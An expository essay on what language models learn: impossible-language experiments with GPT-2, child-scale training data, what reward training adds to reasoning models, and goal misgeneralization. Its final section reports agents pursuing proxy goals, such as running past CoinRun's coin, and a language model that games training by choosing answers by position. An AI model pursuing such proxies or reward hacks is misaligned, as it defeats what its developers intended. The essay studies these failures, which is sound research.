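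The total of 28 combines results that differ widely between rules. When the rule swapped neighbouring words, the real language was easier in eight of the nine languages. When the rule reversed the whole sentence, the real language was easier in two of nine, and the same was true when it exchanged only the first and third words. The remaining three rules together gave 16 out of 27. Because these differences partly cancel in the total, it does not show that GPT-2 is indifferent to every rule.

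In the count, a tiny gap between learning curves also matters as much as a large one, and many of the curves almost coincided. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per run, which is just enough to train one model on each of nine texts (six altered and three baselines) in nine languages. With single runs, chance could easily decide which of two nearly identical curves is lower.

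### How the set-up can change the answer

One source of disagreement is the choice of rules. Exchanging the first and third words leaves most of a long sentence untouched, so it can barely change the average perplexity. Yang and colleagues mostly used rules that scrambled the whole sentence. A study with a larger share of mild rules will find a smaller difference even if the model's bias is the same.

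The baseline also matters. In Kallini and colleagues' moved-marker test, the model had to learn whether the marker should be singular or plural as well as where it went. Ziv and colleagues put an identical marker after every verb, so the model had to learn only its position. Even with a well-chosen baseline, lower perplexity doesn't always mean a model has learned a language better, because some languages are more predictable than others.

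Yang and colleagues rearranged words within noun phrases. One of their rules turned "the three fantastically interesting books" into "books three the fantastically interesting", an order of noun, number, determiner and adjective that linguists have not found in any language. The altered texts had lower perplexity than the originals. Applying English's own usual order without exception, which removes phrases like "a beautiful five days", also lowered perplexity, since both changes made the text more regular. A separate test measured whether each model gave higher probability to sentences that followed its own language's order. Models trained on the two unattested orders did worse on this test than models trained on real text.

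The choice of languages most affects the search for a boundary between possible and impossible languages. Arabic and English differ in their word endings and in how a program divides them into tokens, so one could be harder to predict than the other for reasons unrelated to whether people can learn it. Ziv and colleagues found that perplexity varied more between languages than between the versions of any one language. This shows that perplexity alone can't identify an impossible language, but it's weak evidence about whether a model is biased against a particular change to a particular language.

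These choices do not explain everything. Kallini and colleagues and Yang and colleagues found reversed English harder than its baseline, while Ziv and colleagues found it easier. The rule was essentially the same, so the difference must come from the text, how it was split into tokens, or the training settings. Ziv and colleagues trained on Wikipedia, used a simple tokenizer that splits text at spaces for every language, and, unlike the others, did not gradually raise the learning rate at the start of training. They admit that such choices could reverse the result, but argue that a sound measure of learning bias should not be so fragile. They are right, but this counts against their own conclusion as much as their opponents'. If a training setting can decide which version is easier, neither result shows a fixed bias in GPT-2's design.

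*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) does little to settle this. Wang and Ma trained GPT-2 on reversed English and on English with "NOT" at the start or end of each sentence, depending on whether the sentence had an even or odd number of words. On the BabyLM text, the reversed version was clearly harder for the model than normal English, and the "NOT" version was about as easy. They ran each condition only once, which they say rules out formal statistical conclusions.

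### Why shuffling is harder than reversing

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has a bias towards *information locality*, the tendency of words that help predict each other to be close together. This would explain much of the ranking, because a full reversal keeps every pair of neighbouring words together while a shuffle scatters them.

Locality might also explain the moved-marker result without any knowledge of grammar. The marker comes either directly after the verb or four words later, and both positions can be defined by counting words. A model's preference for the nearer position is therefore not evidence that it organizes sentences into phrases. The linguist Tim Hunter raised a related objection in 2025 and proposed pairs of languages that would test for phrase structure.

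In *Informational Antilocality and the Locality Bias in LLMs*, McInnerney, Storks and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of distance between related symbols by inventing languages with only six symbols. Suppose one generator produces A B C and another, independent of it, produces 1 2 3. Written one after the other, they make A B C 1 2 3, and each symbol helps predict the next one from the same generator, which is right beside it. Interleaved, they make A 1 B 2 C 3, and a learner must look past the previous symbol to find one that helps predict the next. With more generators, it must look further back.

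GPT-2 learned the interleaved languages more slowly, and generally took longer as the distance increased. But its error eventually came within 1% of the best possible on all of these simple languages. Studies that compare early progress may therefore disagree with studies that compare final performance, even about the same model.

Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, tested locality by asking models trained on altered text to restore the original English. On short spoken sentences, the models exactly restored about 29% of those partly reversed, 17% of those shuffled in groups of three, and 23% of those shuffled completely. These results don't fit a simple rule that greater distance always makes recovery harder, since complete shuffling separates words the most. But when the sentences were longer, the models recovered far fewer of the completely shuffled ones.

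Scale may weaken the bias against impossible languages. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models on altered BabyLM text. A three-billion-parameter Llama model had 0.5% lower perplexity on fully reversed English than on its baseline. In the Qwen family, moving the verb marker four words raised perplexity by 2.2% in a half-billion-parameter model and by 1.2% in a 14-billion-parameter model. Fixed shuffles still raised perplexity by 17% in the larger Qwen model.

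Jia and colleagues conclude that large models can master impossible languages, much as Chomsky said. But the Llama and Qwen models had already trained on enormous amounts of ordinary text, so the experiment is more like teaching an unnatural code to a fluent English speaker than raising a child on one. It shows that a large pretrained model can adapt to such rules, but not whether it would learn them as easily from scratch.

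### Do the results count against language models?

For Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, these experiments support Chomsky. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Random shuffles contain no word order to learn, so any learner will do badly on them.
2. Shuffles that depend on sentence length amount to a separate random language for each length, so any learner will find them harder than one language.
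3. The remaining impossible languages are often almost as easy for models as English.
4. People have a bias that prevents them from learning such languages in the normal way.
5. So language models lack a bias that people have, and are not adequate models of human language learning.

The first two steps are sound, and they remove the largest differences that Kallini and colleagues found. Bowers and Mitchell also argue that a model's failure on some languages is no surprise, because under the "no free lunch" theorems a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. But we can't tell from the theorems which languages a learner will fail on, so it is still informative that GPT-2 does better on text where related words are close together, as they are in human languages.

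Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote Kallini's study, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe it, because every altered version was harder to learn than English, not just two. They are right, but the differences were small for the reversed text and the moved marker, the cases that matter most to Chomsky's argument. Futrell and Mahowald don't require a model to share every human bias. They also argue that the biases needed to learn a language can be soft preferences rather than strict limits on grammar, and that some of these preferences may help with tasks other than language.

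The two sides are partly answering different questions. GPT-2's success with reversed sentences counts against proposing it as a complete model of a child, but doesn't refute the narrower claim that GPT-2 and people share a bias towards locality. The essay's claim of *equal* ease is false for some altered languages and close to true for others, at least for the models that researchers have tested.

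In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible natural languages*, Kallini and Potts (2025) propose using the disagreements to improve the models. Researchers would train models on pairs of possible and impossible languages, state which features of a model correspond to which features of human cognition, and then redesign the models to separate the pairs better. One redesign would weaken a model's almost perfect memory for earlier words, because human memory is limited. If the models became good enough at separating the pairs, their behaviour might help researchers decide whether a language is possible when this is uncertain.

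The programme can become circular, because researchers who keep adjusting a model until it rejects the languages they already consider impossible will get a model that matches their assumptions. To make it testable, they would have to set aside some languages while designing the model, predict how hard people will find those languages, and then check the predictions. Checking them would require better evidence about people.

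### What people can learn

Most of the human evidence comes from adults learning an artificial second language. In 1993 Neil Smith and colleagues taught a language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional talent for languages, and to a group of ordinary adults. Mitchell and Bowers report that everyone learned the natural rules, only the ordinary adults eventually learned to negate a sentence by reversing its subject and verb, and nobody learned to mark emphasis on the third word of a sentence. Smith and colleagues thought the ordinary adults had used general intelligence to learn the unnatural negation rule. Mohammadi and colleagues caution that evidence of this kind is limited.

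Musso, Moro and colleagues (2003), in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct*, taught German speakers real rules of Italian or Japanese along with invented rules that used the same words. One invented rule formed a question by reversing the whole sentence, and another put the negative after the third word. Activity in Broca's area, a part of the brain involved in grammar, increased over time as people learned the real rules but not as they learned the invented ones. Tettamanti, Moro and colleagues (2002), in *Neural correlates for the acquisition of natural language syntax*, had found something similar in 14 adults. Those who were better at the grammatical rules had more activity in Broca's area, but those who were better at the nongrammatical rules did not.

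Accounts of Musso's experiment differ on whether people learned the impossible rules. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' *Artificial grammar learning*, people could learn and process the new language only when it followed natural principles. But Mitchell and Bowers write that the learners mastered both kinds of rule and responded faster to the natural ones. Futrell and Mahowald also write that people learned the impossible version of Italian about as accurately and as quickly as the real one. If so, the experiment suggests that adults learn impossible rules in a different way from natural ones, not that they cannot learn them.

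Looking inside a model might reveal a difference of that kind, which perplexity can't do because it measures only how well the model predicts. Kallini and colleagues exchanged internal activity between a model reading a singular subject and the same model reading a plural one, to see which exchanges changed the predicted marker. Information about the subject took much the same route through the network whether the marker came directly after the verb or four words later. This hints at a contrast with people, who seem to use the brain differently for the two kinds of rule. But the comparison is loose, because a brain scan and an exchange of activity measure different things.

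Neither study of adults shows what happens when a child's first language is an impossible one. Kallini and Potts point out that raising children on such a language to find out would be deeply unethical.

### Learning from a child's share of text

Chomsky and his co-authors also claimed that children need far less language than machines. Yang and colleagues equate their 10 million words with what a child hears in the first two to five years. Alex Warstadt and colleagues started the BabyLM Challenge in 2023 to find out how much models could learn from similar amounts. Entrants could train on 10 million or 100 million words, much of it transcribed speech. A child hears at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, and typical large models train on a thousand to ten thousand times as many.

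In the first competition, the best entries outscored some models trained on trillions of words, mainly through changes to the network's design. Many entrants tried presenting simple text before complex text, as a child might hear it, but this seldom helped much. The best approach in 2024 trained one model both to predict the next word and to fill in missing words. No entry that year beat the organizers' baselines at learning from pictures and text together, although children learn words while looking at what people are talking about.

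These results show that a neural network can learn much English grammar without trillions of words. They don't show that models can learn from as little exposure as children do, because models usually go through the same text many times, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The 2024 entries that used more computing also tended to score better.

Broad tests of grammar also don't show which rule a model has learned when several would fit. Questions with two verbs, like the one about the accordion, can show whether it learned a rule based on word order or one based on sentence structure. In the recurrent-network experiments, only some network designs tended to learn the rule based on sentence structure, and they did so more often when the training sentences also had subject-verb agreement.

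In 2020 Warstadt and colleagues measured how much pretraining a model needs before it favours grammatical rules. They trained models to classify sentences using labels that fitted both a grammatical rule, such as whether the main verb ends in "-ing", and a superficial one, such as whether the sentence contains "the". They then tested the models on sentences where the two rules disagreed. Models could represent the grammatical features after relatively little pretraining, but relied on them over the superficial ones with some regularity only after about 30 billion words, some 300 times the larger BabyLM allowance.

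The kind of text matters as well as the amount. In 2023 Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen found that pretraining on speech to children gave models a preference for structural rules with about a tenth as much text as pretraining on Wikipedia or web pages required. The models still had to learn from examples of the task, though. In the same year Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained networks from scratch on fewer than ten million words of speech to children and tested them on questions with two verbs. The networks predicted such speech well, but their questions fitted the word-order rule better than the structural one.

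Children do better at this than networks trained on a similar amount of speech, although children also benefit from seeing the world and talking to people. In 1987 Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama got three- to five-year-olds to ask a puppet questions such as "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse happy?" The children made mistakes, but none of them said "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", as the word-order rule would produce. A 2008 study by Ben Ambridge and colleagues did find some errors of this type, so children's command of the correct rule isn't perfect.

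### Building in some structure

If children learn from less data than neural networks because they begin with a better inductive bias, engineers might give networks a better bias too. They could add a *stack*, a form of memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. A stack suits nested sentences such as "The dog that the cat chased ran", where a reader must hold "the dog" in memory while reading about the cat, then return to the dog. Earlier studies had found that adding a stack to a language model could make it learn from less data and favour structural rules.

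Some languages also have dependencies that cross. Swiss German allows the equivalent of "We Hans the house helped paint", where "Hans" goes with "helped" and "the house" with "paint". A stack returns "the house" first, when the learner needs "Hans". In *Typological Alignment of Stack-Based Language Models on Mildly Context-Sensitive Artificial Languages*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2026) tested small networks with stacks on 32 artificial languages with such sentences. Each network trained on 70,000 short sentences and was then tested on longer and more complicated ones. The networks with stacks had difficulty with crossed dependencies, so a bias that helps with one human construction can hinder learning another. Of these networks, those with limited working memory generalized better.

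Tom McCoy and Tom Griffiths tried a less rigid approach in 2025. They first trained a network on many small artificial languages drawn from a statistical model of which patterns are likely, to give the network a bias toward those patterns. It could then learn new artificial patterns from few examples and some English grammar from ordinary sentences. Bowers and Mitchell object that this hardly reduced the amount of English the network needed. A learner of English has to learn thousands of words and how each is used, as well as sentence patterns, and a bias toward certain patterns helps little with the words.

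## What reward training adds to a language model

The small models trained on altered English learned only by predicting text. Developers also train leading models with rewards, and scores in mathematics and programming rose sharply once they began to reward answers that a program could check. Some of that skill comes from the reward, and some was already in the pretrained model. Researchers can measure the learner's contribution more easily in a language model than in a child, because they can keep a copy of the model from before the reward training and compare it with the rewarded one.

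### Sampling, scoring and adjusting

In a common method of reward training on checkable problems, each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem. It picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the answers differ.
2. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives it a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group.
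4. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the better answers more probable and the worse ones less probable.

The comparison in the third step is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, $G$ is the number of answers and sd is their standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) describes this as a basic limitation of the method.

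Reward can select only what the model sometimes produces, as Roitblat argued about reward in general. If $p$ is the chance that a single answer is right, the chance of at least one right answer in eight is $1-(1-p)^8$. That is about 94% for a model that is right 30% of the time, but only about 0.8% for one that is right 0.1% of the time.

But training can change what the model sometimes produces. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the solution about 0.1% of the time. If practice on shorter problems raises its success at each step to 90%, it completes the long solution about 35% of the time, and 97% of batches contain a right answer. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now solve a problem that it almost never solved before. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) proposes using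 this effect by training on easier problems before harder ones.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports the best-known test of this method. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, took a pretrained model and skipped the usual stage of training it to imitate worked examples. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. The company rewarded correct final answers and a format that separated the reasoning from the answer, but it did not score the reasoning. After 10,400 training steps with 32 questions each, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

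The trained model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote much longer answers than before, checked its work and tried other approaches. Partway through training, it suddenly began to use the word "wait" more often when reconsidering a step. DeepSeek concluded that the model had developed these strategies by itself once it had the right incentives.

The experiment shows that nobody has to demonstrate such strategies during reward training, but not that reward created them. The model had already trained on a huge amount of text, and people who write out solutions often check them and start again. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites several studies that found backtracking and checking in models before any reward training. According to *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues found in 2025 that models without these habits improved less from the same reward training, and that models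 gained more if they first trained on text rich in such habits. So the results of reward training depend heavily on what the model learned before it.

### Rewards that carry no information

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the reward with worse ones to test how much it mattered. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The model scored 49.4% before reward training.

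| What the training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 24.1 |
| Answers picked at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer written in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding wrong answers could still teach a model something, since many of them were close to the right ones. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the improvement that followed it must have come from something the model already had. Random and wrong rewards nearly always failed to improve models from two other families, Llama and OLMo, and sometimes made them worse.

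Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen model's use of Python code. Before reward training, the model wrote code in 65% of its answers, and those answers were correct far more often than the rest. It could not run the code, so it had to predict the output itself. Even random rewards raised the share of answers with code above 90%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training, but the same opening cut a Llama model's score by more than half.

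It is harder to see how random rewards could strengthen a habit. In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute this to a limit on how far one training update can change a token's probability. Suppose an update can raise a probability to at most 1.2 times its old value. A token at 50% can't rise above 60%, but a token at 85% can rise all the way to 100%, because 1.2 times 85% is more than 100%. Random rewards push tokens up and down about equally often, but the limit restrains the less favoured tokens more, so the model's existing preferences grow stronger. When the researchers removed the limit, the gains no longer appeared reliably.

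In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a simpler reason for much of the effect, which was that the Qwen model had apparently already seen the test problems. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it supplied the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a newer set of problems, the Qwen model's rate fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems and rewarded answers by how close they came to the right number. Correct rewards steadily improved the model, random ones gave no reliable gain, and reversed ones quickly ruined its performance.

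Contamination of this kind fits another of Shao's results. On the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the models' training data, the weak and spurious rewards changed the Qwen model's score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. But contamination may not explain everything. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also improved Llama models and another Qwen model. They argue that the limit on updates makes a model's answers more predictable but doesn't itself teach the model anything useful. They also cite another group that found no consistent benefit from random rewards, so the cause remains in dispute.

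Random rewards raised the model's score by 21.4 points and correct rewards raised it by 29.1, but in partly different ways. With correct rewards, the model used code more at first and then less as it got better at reasoning in words, which did not happen with random rewards. The 7.7-point difference therefore doesn't measure how much mathematics the correct rewards taught the model. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends running random rewards as a control, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

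### When the original model gets more attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, both before and after reward training. They gave the models many attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded, because a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts will usually fail a test that allows only one.

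The reward-trained models did better when each had one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and then overtook them. On one mathematics test with a 32-billion-parameter model, the original was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

Reward training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while reducing the share of problems it solves in many attempts. Suppose the original model solves problem A half the time and problem B 2% of the time, and reward training raises A to 95% but lowers B to zero. The average score on one attempt rises from 26% to 47.5%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model solves only A. Yue and colleagues saw this pattern in one training run, where accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell.

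A model given many attempts at a mathematics problem can also reach the right answer by guessing, so Yue and colleagues checked the written reasoning for the hardest problems that the models had solved. The original model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 they checked from a set of school problems. Guessing can hardly explain the programming results either, because a program has to pass a series of tests. The evidence that the trained model's solutions were already typical of the original model is weaker, because the researchers measured their probability under the original model for only two problems.

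Yue and colleagues concluded that the original model limits what current reward training can achieve. This claim is testable only if it specifies a number of attempts, because a language model normally gives every possible string of tokens some probability above zero, so any solution it writes after training was possible before. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even tokens picked at random would eventually contain a correct solution. Without a specified number of attempts, no experiment could refute the claim that reward "only brings out what was already there", and Chomsky made the same complaint about reinforcement. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts in most tests, so other researchers could look for exceptions.

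### Exceptions and longer training

Several groups have since found exceptions. According to *AuXSpec* (2026), Liu and colleagues found in 2025 that prolonged reward training most expanded the range of problems a model could solve where the original model was weak. *AuXSpec* trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. With 256 attempts, the model solved 85.7% of the test problems before reward training and 96.3% after it. The reward-trained version solved 33 problems that the earlier version did not, and missed one that the earlier version solved. The gap was still narrowing at 256 attempts, so more attempts might have reduced it further.

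*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) gives stronger evidence from a controlled experiment. The problems had five levels of difficulty, and at the hardest levels the model's basic step-by-step method tended to be too long for the space allowed. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the pretrained model solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels. After reward training, it could solve such problems reliably within 16 attempts. Training the model only to imitate its own correct answers worked faster at first but then stopped helping.

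Agents that search for information have also outperformed their original models after reward training, at least with small numbers of attempts. *KARL* (2026) describes an agent that did better with two attempts after reward training than its original model did with 16. In *PRISM* (2026), a model began to solve programming problems during reward training that it had previously failed in all 16 attempts. However, 16 failures are weak evidence that a model can't solve a problem, because a model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt has a 44% chance of failing all 16.

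Other experiments from the same year had results consistent with Yue's. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after reward training, and found that the original model could solve each one within 64 attempts. Much of the improvement from short training was in formatting, although 2,000 further steps also raised accuracy, measured without regard to format, from 30% to 41%. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) divided gains in physics and competition mathematics into finishing an answer before running out of space, answering correctly more reliably, and solving problems that the original model failed in all eight attempts. The last was rare. People also checked the trained model's seemingly new steps on a sample of the physics problems that only it solved, and found nine out of ten of those steps somewhere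 in the original model's attempts.

That last result shows why both sides can be right. A model may have all the steps of a solution but almost never combine them, as with the ten-step problem. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reward training creates new abilities by making simple steps reliable enough to combine. If "ability" means a set of steps, pretraining supplied most of it, but reward training has sometimes created the ability to finish a problem within a reasonable number of attempts. This second meaning is more useful for predicting what a system will do.

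The effect of reward training also depends on the stage of training. *Ring-Zero* (2026) trained a trillion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts rose early in training and then levelled off, while its accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reward training directly to models partway through pretraining and improved their results with both one attempt and 32. Whether reward training widened the range of problems a model could solve or only made it more reliable depended on what other training came first.

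As of late 2026, reward training has enabled some models to solve problems they previously could not solve in any practical number of attempts. However, many of the gains on familiar mathematics tests come from models more reliably solving problems they could already solve some of the time. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that where new abilities appear, reward works together with search, interaction or new information, and should not be credited alone. This is a fair point, and it also applies to AlphaZero, which combined reward with search.

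### Whether stored data could be enough

In 2021 Silver and colleagues doubted that a system could become generally intelligent by learning only from stored data. They thought such data would be enough only for problems whose solutions it already largely contained. For instance, even a large dataset of squirrels gathering nuts would be unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. They also expected systems that imitate people to be limited to what people already do.

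Experiments on reward training partly support the case for reward maximization. DeepSeek's model scored 15.6% on the AIME after pretraining on text and 77.9% after reward training. Yue's results are more favorable to pretraining, but they overstate how useful the original models are, because the researchers had an answer key. A user with a new problem would have to work out which of 256 different answers is right. Reward training puts some of the information in the answer key into the model, so the user needs fewer attempts.

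Reward training would have achieved very little without earlier training on stored text. An untrained language model writes gibberish, so nearly every batch of answers would be entirely wrong, and the model would learn nothing from it. Silver and colleagues' doubt that stored data is enough has held up so far, but they seem to have underestimated how much a system could learn from that data before receiving any reward.

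Stored data can also come from other models. Yue and colleagues tested a small model that had learned by imitating reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reward-trained model. The small model solved more problems than its original version at every number of attempts they tested. A model can therefore gain abilities from stored examples without being rewarded itself, though in this case the examples came from a model that had learned by trial and error.

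Silver and Sutton argued in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that high-quality human data was running out and could not take AI beyond what people already know, so most further progress would have to come from data that agents generate by acting and observing the results. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that writes proofs a computer can check. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated about 100 million more through practice. Silver and Sutton imagined agents that learn continuously over years from rewards based on measured results in the world. A health assistant's rewards, for example, might depend on a user's heart rate and sleep.

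Part of this forecast has proved accurate. Developers now rely much more on practice with rewards, and agents such as KARL learn partly from the results of their own searches. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 also fit the forecast, though they came from models with both kinds of training. But most of the practice in the experiments above consisted of separate exercises with answers that a program could check, which is very different from years of continuous experience. The experiments also don't show that progress *must* come from experience. Larger gains from pretraining alone would count against that claim, and none of these studies tested whether such gains were possible.

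### Sutton's criticism of language models

In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that language models were the wrong starting point for intelligence. He argued that they learn to imitate what people say, so they predict a person's next words but not what will happen in the world. In his view they have no real goal, because predicting the next token changes nothing outside the model. Without a goal, no action is right or wrong, so a model has nothing to learn from while people use it. He thought animals learn by trying things and seeing the results, and that imitation plays little part.

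Sutton is right about pretraining, but his argument is weaker against models that have also had reward training, because a wrong answer to a checked problem has a consequence for the model. Whether such training gives a model goals of its own is a separate question. When Patel raised mathematics, Sutton answered that working out the consequences of assumptions is different from learning how the physical world behaves. The distinction is fair, but in drawing it he concedes that a language model can have a goal such as finding a proof, which narrows his criticism.

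Patel replied in a later essay that imitation and learning from reward work together, because imitation first gives a model enough skill to sometimes earn a reward. He pointed out that AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, first trained on human games and still became better than any human player. AlphaZero became even stronger without human games, which supports Sutton's view that human examples aren't always necessary.

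Go is unusually easy to learn from reward alone. When a program plays against itself, one side wins even if both play at random, so it gets useful rewards from the first game. A language model that picks tokens at random almost never solves a mathematics problem. AlphaZero's success therefore gives little reason to expect that a language model could learn mathematics from reward alone.

Andrej Karpathy, a computer scientist who helped found OpenAI, questioned Sutton's comparison with animals. A newborn zebra can run within minutes of birth, so it can't have learned this by trial and error in its own lifetime. Karpathy thought of pretraining as a crude substitute for the evolution that prepared the zebra. Sutton's 2021 paper had made the same point with the example of a newborn gazelle. The analogy implies that needing preparation is no sign that a system learns in the wrong way, but not that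 text is the best preparation.

Neither reply addresses Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from what happens to them in use. A person who finds a better way of doing a job can use it the next day. A language model can keep notes and read them later, but its parameters normally stay the same until its developers train it again, no matter how its advice turns out or how much reward training it had before release.

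## Why the same rewards can produce different goals

Several goals can fit a complete record of the rewards a system received in training, and those goals may lead to different behaviour once its surroundings change. Amin and Singh's experimenter had to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour, and could tell the possible rewards apart by rebuilding the maze. Engineers already know the reward they chose, but they need similar tests to find out what the system learned to pursue.

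### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes agents trained to play the video game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned a reward of 10 and ended the level, and there were no other rewards. A program generated levels with many different layouts, but it always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. In training, an agent that learned to go right would therefore earn the same reward as one that learned to get the coin.

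Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization because the agents kept their skills in the new situation but used them to pursue something other than what the reward was for. Falling into the first pit would have been a failure of skill instead.

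To test whether the agents were heading for the wall or simply going right, the researchers made the wall passable. In all 114 cases where an agent reached the wall, it carried on through. The training method also used a second network, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's learning. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin from the same rewards.

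In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the same way still got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, against 55.50% for a baseline agent. The first agent wasn't seeking the coin, but the coin often happened to lie on its route. Someone who saw only its score might have concluded that it was seeking coins but wasn't very good at getting them.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two objectives if both have the same optimal policies in every situation that training includes. More training of the same kind can't separate such objectives, but training that adds situations where their optimal policies differ can. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents went for it much more reliably. When Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022),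 varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level was enough to train agents that found coins anywhere.

Some tasks require more variation. In a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco's agents learned to go to the corner, and they kept relying on location until the cheese could appear over quite a large area. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can produce the wrong goal if situations that distinguish it from the intended goal are rare enough. Suppose a coin worth 1 point is out of place in 1% of levels, and an agent that always goes right picks up half of the misplaced coins by accident. That agent averages 0.995 points, so training would do little to change it. The paper proposes judging an agent by its average shortfall in the worst kind of situation, which here is 0.5 points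 in levels with a misplaced coin.

### Which goal the learner picks up

When the rewards fit several goals, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents in similar mazes tended to favour shape over colour. The difference probably comes from the particular shapes, colours and networks, and nobody could have predicted it from the rewards.

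Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond. Some agents kept one goal, and others switched to a second goal halfway. The researchers then put each agent in mazes with every possible pair of 24 objects, including colours and shapes it had never seen. Training had not taught the agents to choose between objects, but their choices were mostly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, a single score for each object predicted which of the two an agent would reach more often.

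Agents also continued to favour features of their first goal after training on a second. When the two goals shared a feature, agents came to prefer that feature more strongly and developed a weaker preference for the new one. For example, an agent that moved from a red diamond to a red cross would value crosses less than one that moved from a black diamond to a red cross. Similarly, Kamin's rats learned little about a light because they already expected the shock from the noise. Brown and Young drew partly on Rescorla's work to build a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history.

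An agent can also keep pursuing a means after it stops being useful. Langosco's agents earned reward for opening chests, which required keys, and keys were scarce in training. When keys became plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect all of them before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Language models can also learn a substitute for the intended goal. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that learned to choose answers by position when option A was always correct in training.

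### Turner's argument about reward

In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained system tries to get. In his account, the training procedure uses reward to change the system, making the computations that led to the reward more likely to run again in similar situations. Suppose someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen its routines for recognizing rubbish, picking it up and dropping it in. Even if the robot later finds out what the button does, its training will not have strengthened any routine for pressing it.

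One reply is that training should produce systems that seek reward because it selects systems that collect a lot of it. Turner answered that training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in a maze is the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, but most people care more about food and friends than about how many descendants they have. The CoinRun agent also fits Turner's account, since it ran past the coin, its only source of reward. Chomsky complained that Skinner used "is reinforced by" in place of "wants". Turner's argument gives engineers a reason to distinguish the two even when they know exactly what reinforced a system.

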